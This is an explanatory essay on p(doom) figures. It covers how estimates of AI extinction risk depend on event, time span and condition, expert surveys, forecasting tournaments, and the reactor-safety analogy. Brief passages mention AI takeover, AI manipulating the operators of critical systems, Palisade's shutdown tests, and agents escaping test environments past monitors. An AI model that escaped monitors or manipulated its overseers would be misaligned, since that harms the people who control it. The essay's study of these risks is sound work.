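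### An event, a time span and a condition

A complete figure has the form

P(event by a certain date | condition) = *x*,

where the vertical bar means "assuming that". Leaving out any of the three parts can change the number a great deal.

Christiano's earlier figures show how much a p(doom) estimate depends on which event it covers. In 2023 he gave about a 50 per cent chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He gave about 20 per cent each to extinction and an AI takeover, which overlap. News reports gave his figure as a 50 per cent chance of "doom", so a reader who took "doom" to mean extinction would have thought his estimate was about two and a half times as high as it was.

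A p(doom) figure can easily lose its time span when people repeat it. The Los Angeles Times correctly reports that Hubinger meant the next decade, which ends in September 2036, but the summary at the top of the same article says "this decade", which ends about six years sooner. Confusing a decade with the period until 2100 makes a bigger difference. If a 10 per cent risk per decade continued unchanged until 2100, the total risk would be 1 − 0.9⁷·⁴, or about 54 per cent. A 10 per cent risk for the whole period, spread evenly, is only about 1.4 per cent per decade. The risk probably isn't spread evenly, since many people expect most of the danger to come soon after somebody builds a superintelligent system, but then the forecaster has to say when that will be.

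Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, distinguish p(doom) from p(doom | TAI). They say p(doom) typically refers to the probability of extinction within this century. p(doom | TAI) is the probability of extinction once transformative AI exists, by which they mean systems that can do every economically valuable task better than people. The second figure can be much higher because it excludes every future in which nobody builds such a system.

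Two public figures look very different until we write them out. Hubinger says more than 10 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the chance of extinction to a coin toss, according to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on a series of interviews. Irving has specified that his figure assumes somebody creates superintelligence. So the two claims are:

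- Hubinger: P(extinction from AI by September 2036) > 10 per cent
- Irving: P(extinction from AI | somebody creates superintelligence) ≈ 50 per cent

Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that somebody creates superintelligence early enough for it to take effect by 2036. On Irving's figure, the chance of extinction by then is 0.25 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent, which agrees with Hubinger. If the first chance is only 10 per cent, the result is 5 per cent, and the two men disagree about how soon superintelligence will arrive, not about how dangerous it is.

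Another condition concerns what people do about the danger. Imagine a forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe if governments adopt no new safeguards and 5 per cent if they do, and who thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that they will. Her overall figure is

0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10 per cent.

If a politician reads "10 per cent" and decides that safeguards are unnecessary, the 30 per cent estimate applies instead. A comment on an article by the writer Richard Hanania similarly argues that some optimists may give low figures because they expect governments to ban or curb the technology, so those figures are no argument against regulation.

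A study by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland specifies all three parts unusually well. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes how 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 kinds of risk over three anonymous rounds, reading each other's reasons and revising their answers. They gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The $100 billion threshold is a tenth of the damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise and less than the damage Hurricane Katrina caused.

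The experts also estimated the risks if people adopted cost-effective safeguards. Every estimate fell, and only five stayed above 10 per cent. The event, the date and the experts were the same, so the difference came from assuming the safeguards.

NDTV summarises this study as a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm, directly after reporting Hinton's 10 per cent for extinction. The study's figure concerns a much smaller disaster than extinction, and the summary merges 18 separate estimates into one. If 18 risks each had exactly a 10 per cent chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent. If they always occurred together, it would be 10 per cent. The actual chance depends on how much the risks overlap, so it can't be calculated from the separate estimates alone.

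Some of this study's percentages are shares of experts, which can be mistaken for probabilities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 21.6 per cent of the experts named dangerous capabilities among their three greatest concerns. The chart that Scribner reproduces shows an estimated 21.5 per cent chance that dangerous capabilities will cause a catastrophe on the present path. The two figures are close only by coincidence.

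| Source of the figure | Event | Time span | Condition | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | Human extinction | Next ten years | None stated | Over 10% |
| Irving, 2026 | Human extinction | None stated | Somebody creates superintelligence | About 50% |
| Christiano, 2023 | Humanity irreversibly messes up its future | Ten years after powerful AI | Somebody builds powerful AI | About 50% |
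| MIT panel, on dangerous capabilities | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage | 2025 to 2030 | Present path continues | 21.5% |

Some p(doom) figures conflict even when written out in full. LeCun's 0.01 per cent and Yampolskiy's 99.9 per cent would be compatible if LeCun thought nobody would ever build a superintelligent system, but he expects very capable AI and thinks people will manage it.

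### Four surveys of AI researchers

A famous person's p(doom) figure is one person's estimate. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 to find out what AI researchers in general believe.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 researchers about high-level machine intelligence, defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents supposed that such machines existed and estimated how likely various long-run effects on humanity would be. The median probability for an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, was 5 per cent. The medians for the five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, add up to only 80 per cent. Each median can come from a different person, so together they don't describe any one researcher's view.

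The 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), divided its 2,778 respondents between several versions of the question about extinction. One version, which set no time limit, asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent from 1,321 people. A second version added "within the next 100 years". Its median was also 5 per cent, but the mean was lower, at 14.4 per cent.

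A third version asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and the median answer was 10 per cent. This event should be less probable than the one in the first version, which includes disasters that AI causes in any way. Different researchers answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves. A likely explanation is that naming a cause makes a disaster easier to picture. Depending on the wording, between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The framing of the question also drew criticism in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

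AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. On the general question, which set no date, the median answer was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent. The pooled answers to all three wordings, from 1,489 people, had a mean of 18.2 per cent. About 51 per cent of these respondents gave at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent. The fullest press account is *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

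The median on the general question doubled in a year, from 5 to 10 per cent, while the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. Respondents' use of round numbers could account for much of the difference. Suppose 100 people all answer either 5 or 10 per cent. If 51 of them say 5, the median is 5. If two of them switch to 10, the median becomes 10. In the pooled 2024 answers, a bare majority gave 10 per cent or more, so a small shift the other way would have brought the median back down. Researchers may well have become more worried, but by less than the doubling of the median suggests.

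The respondents also disagree widely, which the median does not show. In the 2024 answers Hanania cites, the median was 10 per cent, but a quarter of respondents gave 1 per cent or less and another quarter gave at least 25. Hanania asks what a non-expert should do with such a spread, since people usually defer to experts when the experts agree.

In the same survey, wording had its strongest effect on a question about dates. Researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50 per cent chance of existing by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, the answer was 2098. The dates are 56 years apart, even though a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people would seem able to do every job. Grace and her colleagues don't know why the gap is so large, though differences in the definitions and questions may contribute. *Artificial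 General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats such framing effects as a general weakness of expert surveys. These effects also matter for p(doom), because someone who expects a dangerous technology in 2098 has less reason to fear extinction this century than someone who expects it in 2042.

### Forecasters who argued for months

A survey respondent may spend a minute on the question. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to see what would happen if people spent much longer. Experts and "superforecasters" made predictions, explained them and tried to persuade one another. Superforecasters have an unusually accurate record on earlier forecasting questions, mostly about events a few months or years away.

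The experts' median probability for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent. Although both groups were given the same event and date and had discussed the subject, their medians still differed by a factor of about eight. When the Institute later scored the short-term predictions, neither group was clearly more accurate overall, and both had expected slower progress in AI than occurred. We therefore can't use the scores to decide which group to believe about 2100.

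The Institute tried again with a smaller group of people who were either worried about AI or sceptical of the danger. Researchers call this an adversarial collaboration, because opponents work together to find out where they differ. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) report in *Why They Disagree* that months of structured discussion produced little convergence. If the two sides had merely misunderstood each other, that should have been enough time to clear it up.

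Koçak and colleagues looked for the source of such disagreements in interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They used a group of language models to extract arguments and sort the premises into current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. Their material on existential risk includes 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. The two sides rarely disagreed about current facts, but they differed over forecasts and causes. For example, LeCun and Yampolskiy agree about what current systems can do and both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people will be able to recover from its failures.

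People on a podcast may not give the reasons that convinced them, and the models often had to supply a premise that the speaker left unstated. But the result fits Bates's survey, in which people differed most over whether anybody could contain a misaligned system. This is a disagreement about mechanisms, which a p(doom) figure only sums up, so two people could compare their figures without discussing it.

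In another project, the Institute asked a panel of experts what percentage of panellists would say in 2030 that each of several scenarios best matched the state of AI. The average answer for the rapid-progress scenario was 23 per cent, which the Institute first reported as an ordinary probability. It corrected the report after a critic who writes as titotal objected, as a comment on *Introducing LEAP* describes. An expert who was certain that progress would be slow, but expected 23 per cent of her colleagues to misjudge it, would answer 23 per cent even though her probability of rapid progress was zero.

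### Percentages, odds and round numbers

The answer format also affects people's estimates. When researchers asked members of the public for the chance of extinction as "1 in X" odds instead of a percentage, typical estimates fell by several orders of magnitude.

Most people answer a percentage question in whole numbers, and the smallest whole number above zero is 1. Someone who thinks an outcome is very unlikely but can't rule it out will probably write 1 per cent, or one in a hundred. Given a blank after "one in", the same person might write a million, which makes the estimate 10,000 times smaller even though the feeling behind it may be identical. The odds question may also skew answers by reminding people of lotteries and lightning strikes. People who have never thought about the subject may have no settled belief for either question to measure.

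AI researchers presumably have firmer opinions, but they answer in percentages too. This format is most likely to affect the quarter of them who gave 1 per cent or less in 2024. If everyone in that quarter had written 1 per cent but meant one in a million, correcting their answers would lower the survey's mean by only a quarter of a percentage point, from 18.3 to about 18, but the lower quartile could fall from 1 per cent to nearly zero. This kind of error therefore matters a great deal for claims about how small the sceptics think the risk is, but hardly at all for the claim that researchers on average see a substantial risk.

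Ten per cent is an especially convenient round number because it sounds serious without sounding certain. Hubinger used it as a threshold, saying only that the risk was higher. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind did the same in the interviews that Smartmania describes, where he put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more and called that an absurdly high number. Either speaker's own estimate could therefore be 11 per cent or 60.

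People also adjust their figures towards those of others. In 2024 Hinton said his independent impression was that the risk was above 50 per cent, but he put it at 10 to 20 per cent after taking account of what other people think. This is a sensible way to treat the opinions of well-informed colleagues, but it becomes a problem when someone collects many such figures and counts them as separate evidence. If ten researchers have each moved towards the others' estimates, their agreement is partly a result of that adjustment.

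For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question, five times each. The models' figure of 10 per cent matches the median of the 2024 survey. According to the paper, these aren't independent judgements, because the models probably repeat what they learned in training, including published surveys of experts. Most of the models may have got the number from the same few polls, in which case their agreement adds little support for it.

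It is less clear whether people hold back in public. If they feared looking alarmist, we would expect them to give higher figures anonymously. A comment on *Existential risk from AI survey results* finds that a prediction of this kind doesn't fit the data well, since three earlier anonymous surveys produced notably lower figures than the new one. Those surveys went to different people, which may matter more than anonymity.

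### Who answers

AI Impacts sent its 2024 survey to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in one of five leading conferences or a journal the year before. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 per cent, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. About 760 of those who answered a question on extinction, or about 4 per cent of everyone invited, gave it at least a 10 per cent chance. The true share could range from close to 4 per cent, if none of the people who didn't reply would have given that answer, to about 96 per cent, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey's size alone doesn't show where the true share lies between them.

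People disagree even about the direction of the bias. A reader of Grace's forum post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that unconcerned researchers hadn't opened the 2023 survey, which had a 15 per cent response rate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that AI surveys in general may instead attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Grace and her colleagues took steps to reduce and measure such biases, and in 2023 they found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates. That is reassuring about traits they could compare, such as career stage, but they couldn't know the opinions of people who never answered.

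The 2024 sample also probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to at the conferences where AI Impacts found its names. Those employees know the most about the newest systems, but they also have reasons to distort their answers. The Los Angeles Times mentions the suspicion that companies emphasise danger to attract regulation that would burden smaller competitors. In the interviews described by Smartmania, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her.

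Those interviews show how skewed a sample can be. Palisade Research, the group that ran the shutdown tests, approached people it already knew, and those with something to say were more likely to accept. It says that members of safety teams are over-represented. In a survey of 59 leading figures in existential risk and AI safety before a summit in February 2026, the median probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports an average of 50.5 per cent among an audience at Harvard before the event began. The audience had chosen to come to an event about this risk, and the wording differed a little from the AI Impacts question, so the average is very weak evidence of opinion at Harvard and no evidence of what AI researchers think.

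For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and received 111 responses. He asked how strongly they agreed with nine statements. Despite the title, he reports no p(doom) figures. The answers fell into two clusters, from people who see AI as a tool they can control and people who see it as an agent they may not be able to control.

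Of the respondents, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate such risks. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both, which a single probability would not show. Holding both views is reasonable for someone who thinks the risk is 2 per cent but keeps hearing that it is 50 per cent.

Field also found that 63 per cent of his respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. People who knew the idea better were less likely to think others overstate the risks, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. The evidence for this is thin. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion. People who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about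 it, so their worry could explain their familiarity. About a tenth of the sample were safety researchers, who know the terms and are worried, and most of them came from the same fellowship programme as Field. He also gave everyone a short text to read, usually a warning about AI or another technology, and it barely changed their opinions.

Surveys can also ask what people want done, which they may find easier to answer than a question about probabilities. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Someone could want this because they put the chance of extinction at 30 per cent, or because they put it at 1 per cent and think that is far too high.

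## Whether the figures carry real precision

An insurer who gives a driver a 2 per cent chance of crashing next year can point to records of thousands of similar drivers. Nobody has such records for human extinction, so anyone who puts the risk from AI at 10 per cent needs other support for the number. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that nobody has found such support. They reissued the essay in October 2026 because they thought these figures were more influential than ever but no more rigorous.

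### Three ways to support a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters cannot convince a sceptic of their estimates of extinction risk from AI by counting past cases, reasoning from a theory, or pointing to their own track records.

To count past cases, a forecaster needs a reference class, the set of cases from which she takes a frequency. Choosing one always involves some judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that an estimate of someone's risk of a car accident might vary by 20 per cent depending on which drivers the insurer counts, which is good enough for insurance. Greece's possible departure from the euro in 2015 had no exact precedent, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock suggested comparing it with failed negotiations or withdrawals from treaties. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan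 and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

The choice of comparison also greatly affects the estimate. No past invention has wiped out humanity, but there are many extinctions to count if AI is classed with the arrival of a more capable species.

A good theory can support a precise probability even without a count of past cases. In one story, Sherlock Holmes gives himself exactly a two-thirds chance of catching a thief, because he has worked out that the thief is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Asteroids are the nearest real example. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests. Nobody has a comparable model of AI. Some researchers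 estimate when AI will match people by assuming that it needs as many computations as a human brain, but this is a much weaker assumption, and it doesn't help estimate whether people would lose control.

That leaves the forecaster's own judgement. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 per cent or less, after months of trying to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' reasons. Some thought AI might manipulate the people who run critical systems. Others thought it might cool the planet to make computers run faster, or look for resources in space and leave us alone. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation but don't think it gives the experts' hunches any special authority.

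They also suspect the figures are too high, because people who believe AI can transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and the forecasting community overlaps with groups that already worry about extinction. A few elections would expose a consistent bias among election forecasters, but extinction forecasts can't be checked this way.

Another of their reasons is less convincing. One common scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero chance to an event that then happens, so they think an unsure forecaster will lean towards the top of her range. But they note in a footnote that the rule rewards her for reporting the average of that range, which should also be her credence.

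Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is narrower than the essay's title may suggest. The new preface calls numerical forecasts good in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts. He and Kapoor trust forecasts of AI milestones more, since forecasters can build a record on them, though it matters how a question defines the milestone. On the forecasting site Metaculus, more than 1,300 people together gave a 96 per cent chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. The question defined intelligence by performance in graduate exams, so Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy.

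They oppose a government restricting people's freedom because of a p(doom) figure. A minister who bans the open release of AI models owes an explanation to everyone who loses by the ban. Citing experts who put the risk at 10 per cent does little to explain the ban if those experts can't explain their figure.

### Degrees of belief without a count

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks people should go on giving such numbers. In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, he imagines the head of an expert team reporting that people are "very unlikely" to reach Mars by 2050. People are also very unlikely to reach Pluto or the Andromeda Galaxy by then, but the three are not equally unlikely. A percentage lets her express the difference, and a listener doesn't have to guess whether "unlikely" means 5 per cent or 25.

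Alexander also has evidence that such numbers can be accurate. Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters, estimates the probability of events like a president's impeachment. Alexander says that events they rate at 17 per cent happen about 17 per cent of the time, so an oil trader who used their estimates would do better over the years than one who picked numbers at random.

Alexander argues that a percentage was never meant to express how much someone knows, in reply to the common objection that it implies more knowledge than anyone has. A fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, and so does a coin that you know is biased, if you don't know which way. You should bet the same way on the first toss of either coin. But ten heads in a row should change your estimate for the biased coin and not for the fair one.

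Alexander goes too far when he thinks that someone who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50 per cent. The podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* attacks this use of the number. The same person would also have to give 50 per cent each to AI killing everyone with a pathogen, through a war, and by causing a famine. If these are separate ways for humanity to end, the total is 150 per cent, which is impossible, so total ignorance doesn't determine a number.

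Alexander's next point, that nobody is totally ignorant about AI, is better. We know that most technologies haven't destroyed the world, and that AI is more likely to do so than a minor invention such as a new nutcracker. A person who weighs such considerations will arrive at some estimate, and Alexander wants to hear it. He accepts that people should be less confident in these figures than in figures about Mars.

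Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander about the principle, but they disagree with him about whether success in forecasting other events carries over to extinction. Samotsvety earned its reputation by forecasting events whose outcomes were soon known. Alexander has shown that "10 per cent" is a clear way to state a belief about extinction, but no track record yet shows that anybody's beliefs about extinction are well calibrated.

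Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of claims about AI, thinks this gap matters less than it seems. He doesn't expect humans to go extinct soon. But in his essay *p(doom)*, he argues that people who dismiss the risk because nobody can estimate it confuse what we can know with what can happen. We can't estimate the chance of a catastrophe from synthetic biology either, and we still take precautions against one.

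Marcus admires how Katja Grace of AI Impacts presented her own figure. After a long calculation she got 19 per cent, then told her audience not to pay it much attention because she "might change it tomorrow". She added that people could change the inputs, for example by finding out what goes on inside AI systems.

The spread of opinion can mislead in a similar way. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* compares AI researchers to cardiologists who look at the same scans and put the chance of heart failure anywhere from 0.1 to 99 per cent. You would doubt the competence of some of those doctors, but if the scans were yours, you wouldn't be reassured and would ask for another test.

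### Doubt about low figures

If nobody can justify a high figure, a very low one seems hard to justify too. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to *increase* existential risk. They also note that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 per cent. They would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times lower, roughly 0.015 per cent. A reader commenting under the essay asks how they can be confident about the effects of restrictions when the uncertainty ought to apply in both directions.

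They had partly answered this in a footnote, arguing that anyone who wants to restrict others' freedom has to justify it, so we need to examine why forecasts might be too high but not why they might be too low. This is a reasonable principle about who has to defend a policy, and it could justify leaving AI companies alone. But it gives us no reason to believe that the risk is small, and the claim that restrictions would make things worse needs its own evidence.

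Thorstad takes the sceptic's side in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, a post on his blog Reflective Altruism. He describes people who claim only a 1 per cent chance that an implausible idea is true, then argue that the enormous stakes justify acting on it. He thinks even 1 per cent needs extensive argument when the idea was implausible to begin with. Otherwise, anyone could claim public money by naming a terrible enough disaster. Carlsmith's six premises and the evidence from recent AI incidents are at least an attempt to provide such an argument, whatever probability they support.

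### What survival would tell us

Suppose one forecaster gives a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe by a certain date and another gives 10 per cent. The date passes and nothing terrible has happened. The first forecaster had given this result a probability of 0.99 and the second had given it 0.90, so it favours the first by

0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1 to 1.

If you had thought the two forecasters equally likely to be right, you would now favour the first by about 52 to 48. To favour her by 20 to 1, you would need 32 independent cases, the smallest *n* for which 1.1ⁿ reaches 20, but we have only one planet to observe. If both forecasters meant their figures to apply to each decade separately, and the decades were independent, 32 cases would take 320 years.

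If someone gives a 99.9 per cent chance of catastrophe by the same date and nothing happens, the result favours the 1 per cent forecaster by 0.99 to 0.001, or 990 to 1. Survival would therefore count much more heavily against a near-certain prediction of doom with an early date than against Hubinger's "more than 10 per cent" within a decade.

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a forecaster's exaggeration of rare dangers is undetectable in practice. One forecaster always states the true probability of an event. The other does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. They answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the first forecaster would score better on the logarithmic score, and about a trillion on another common measure, the Brier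 score.

These numbers are so large partly because only one question in a hundred concerns an event rare enough for the forecasters to disagree, and luck on the other 99 hides the difference. If both answered the *same* questions, all about events with a true probability below 1 per cent, roughly 1,100 would be enough on the logarithmic score. Insurers and safety engineers deal with that many rare events. The missing reference class is a bigger obstacle, because skill at forecasting warehouse fires may not help with forecasting AI.

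Another method, reciprocal scoring, avoids the long wait by rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's answers. It has worked about as well as ordinary scoring on questions such as the effects of Covid policies. With AI, Narayanan and Kapoor expect forecasters to start from the medians published in earlier studies and make small adjustments. The forecasts would then converge without becoming more accurate.

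Earlier events could help show much faster which forecaster is more accurate. Suppose one person thinks AI systems are getting harder to control and gives a 60 per cent chance that a particular test will show this within two years. Another thinks control is getting easier and gives 20 per cent. If the test shows that control is getting harder, the result favours the first person by 3 to 1. Three such independent results would raise that to 27 to 1, a larger ratio than 32 uneventful decades would produce between the 1 and 10 per cent forecasts. But both people would have to say in advance how much each result would change their p(doom). Otherwise, the loser could keep the old figure and change the reasons for it.

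### When the argument itself is wrong

A number can also come from a mistaken argument. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) worked out the correction that Bostrom cited. It averages the chance of disaster if the argument is sound and the chance if it is flawed, weighting each by how likely that case is.

Suppose a sceptic has an argument that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million. There is a 1 per cent chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and if it does, the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent. The result is

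0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005,

or about 1 in 2,000. This is 500 times the sceptic's figure.

A 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2 per cent of the time, even though patients' lives may depend on them. In 1999, NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

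Ord and colleagues suggest considering an argument's theory, model and calculations separately. An astronomer predicting an asteroid's path might have the right theory of gravity but leave a planet out of her model and make an arithmetic error. If the theory has a 99.9 per cent chance of being adequate, the model 99 per cent and the calculation 99.9 per cent, the whole argument has a 98.8 per cent chance of being sound. If two independent arguments reach the same conclusion and each has a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 1 in 10,000.

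They applied this to the Large Hadron Collider, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) suggests allowing a chance of something like 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 that the collider's safety assessment was wrong, and says this chance mostly determines the upper limit on the risk. The actual risk could be lower, because an error in the assessment wouldn't by itself make the collider dangerous.

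The formula changes extreme AI risk figures far more than moderate ones. The table assumes a 20 per cent chance that the argument is flawed and a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe if it is flawed.

| Figure the argument gives | Figure after allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| One in a million | 1% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 99% | 80% |

Someone who is nearly certain that AI is safe, or that it will kill everyone, must also be nearly certain of the argument for that view. This supports the reader who thought that uncertainty should lower confidence in either prediction.

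We can't use the formula to decide what to believe instead, because the 5 per cent was a guess. If the sceptic's argument still has a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, but the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is 0.01 per cent, the answer falls from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 500,000. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point when they say that no model can estimate the chance that the model itself is wrong. The part of the sum that matters most for a low estimate has the least evidence behind it.

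### The reactor study

Nuclear engineers had a similar problem in the 1970s. They wanted the probability of a core melt, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and melts, but no American commercial reactor had ever had one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published an estimate in the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which took a team of about 60 people three years.

The team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a burst pipe, and branches depending on whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system, such as emergency cooling, and traces it back to the broken pumps, stuck valves and human errors that could cause it. The analysts had data on pumps and valves, so they could estimate the chance of an accident that nobody had seen. Carlsmith's chain resembles a single path through an event tree.

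The Reactor Safety Study added up the paths to a core melt and put the chance at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, though it said the true figure could be five times higher or lower. Its summary claimed that a hundred reactors were as likely as a meteorite to kill a thousand Americans in a given year, about one chance in a million. Experience couldn't confirm these figures. American reactors had run for some 200 reactor-years without a melt, but even if the true rate had been 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no melts in that time would still have been 82 per cent.

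Critics attacked the study, and the NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) said in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that they couldn't tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but were certain the study had understated its uncertainty. Lewis said "That's exactly right" when asked on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* whether this meant the findings might be right but nobody could measure whether they were.

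One weakness was the study's treatment of common-cause failures, in which a single event disables several systems. If two pumps each fail once in 1,000 demands, and their failures are independent, both will fail once in a million. But if there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fire that would destroy both, they will fail together about a hundred times as often. Other faults made the study overestimate the risk, such as giving plant operators no credit for improvising during an accident. The power industry's research institute thought the numbers were probably too pessimistic, according to *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, so experts disagreed even about whether the estimates were too high or too low.

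Lewis and colleagues still thought the method was sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. They praised the study for mapping the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident and for showing which kinds mattered most. The study found that small coolant leaks and human error contributed a lot to the risk, and they complained that the NRC's research and regulation didn't reflect these findings.

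The NRC (1979) accepted the review that January. It withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable. But it allowed its staff to use the method to compare accident sequences and reactor designs, provided they had adequate data.

About two months later, an accident involving a small loss of coolant and operator errors destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In *The Reactor Safety Study: The Birth, Death and Rebirth of PRA*, NRC historian Thomas Wellock says the accident rescued the study, because commissions that investigated the accident called for more risk assessment of this kind. By 1982 the NRC was using such assessments to review designs and set inspection priorities.

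The accident gave less support to the study's overall figure for the rate of melts. Even if a hundred reactors had been running since the study came out, a rate of 1 in 20,000 would have given less than a 2 per cent chance of a melt by then. A rate ten times higher would have given about 16 per cent. One accident can't settle the true rate, but it favours the higher one by about nine to one. By contrast, the study had provided a correct and useful list of likely causes more than three years before the accident.

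If every path is really ten times as likely as the analysts thought, their total is badly wrong but their ranking is still right. Uneven errors are more likely to make the ranking wrong too. Lewis and colleagues were unconvinced that fires and earthquakes contributed as little as the study claimed, and any path that analysts underrated or never thought of will be too low on their list or missing from it.

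AI risk researchers could copy the useful half of this work. For example, they could compare the ways an agent might escape a test environment and find out which ones the safeguards most often miss. Carlsmith's chain isn't enough for such a comparison because it follows only one path, and halving any of its six probabilities halves the overall probability.

Some of the data would also be missing. Engineers can count how often a monitor fails to notice an attack, much as they once counted stuck valves, but nobody can count attempts to disempower humanity. For cases like that, Lewis and colleagues recommended that analysts still map the sequences of events and state the limits of what they know, without feeling obliged to quantify anything beyond rough bounds.

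### Ranges in place of single figures

Forecasters can report rough bounds for AI too. Ord later published his own table of existential risks, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that the figures aren't precise but should "show the right order of magnitude". A figure of 10 per cent might then mean anything from 3 to 30 per cent.

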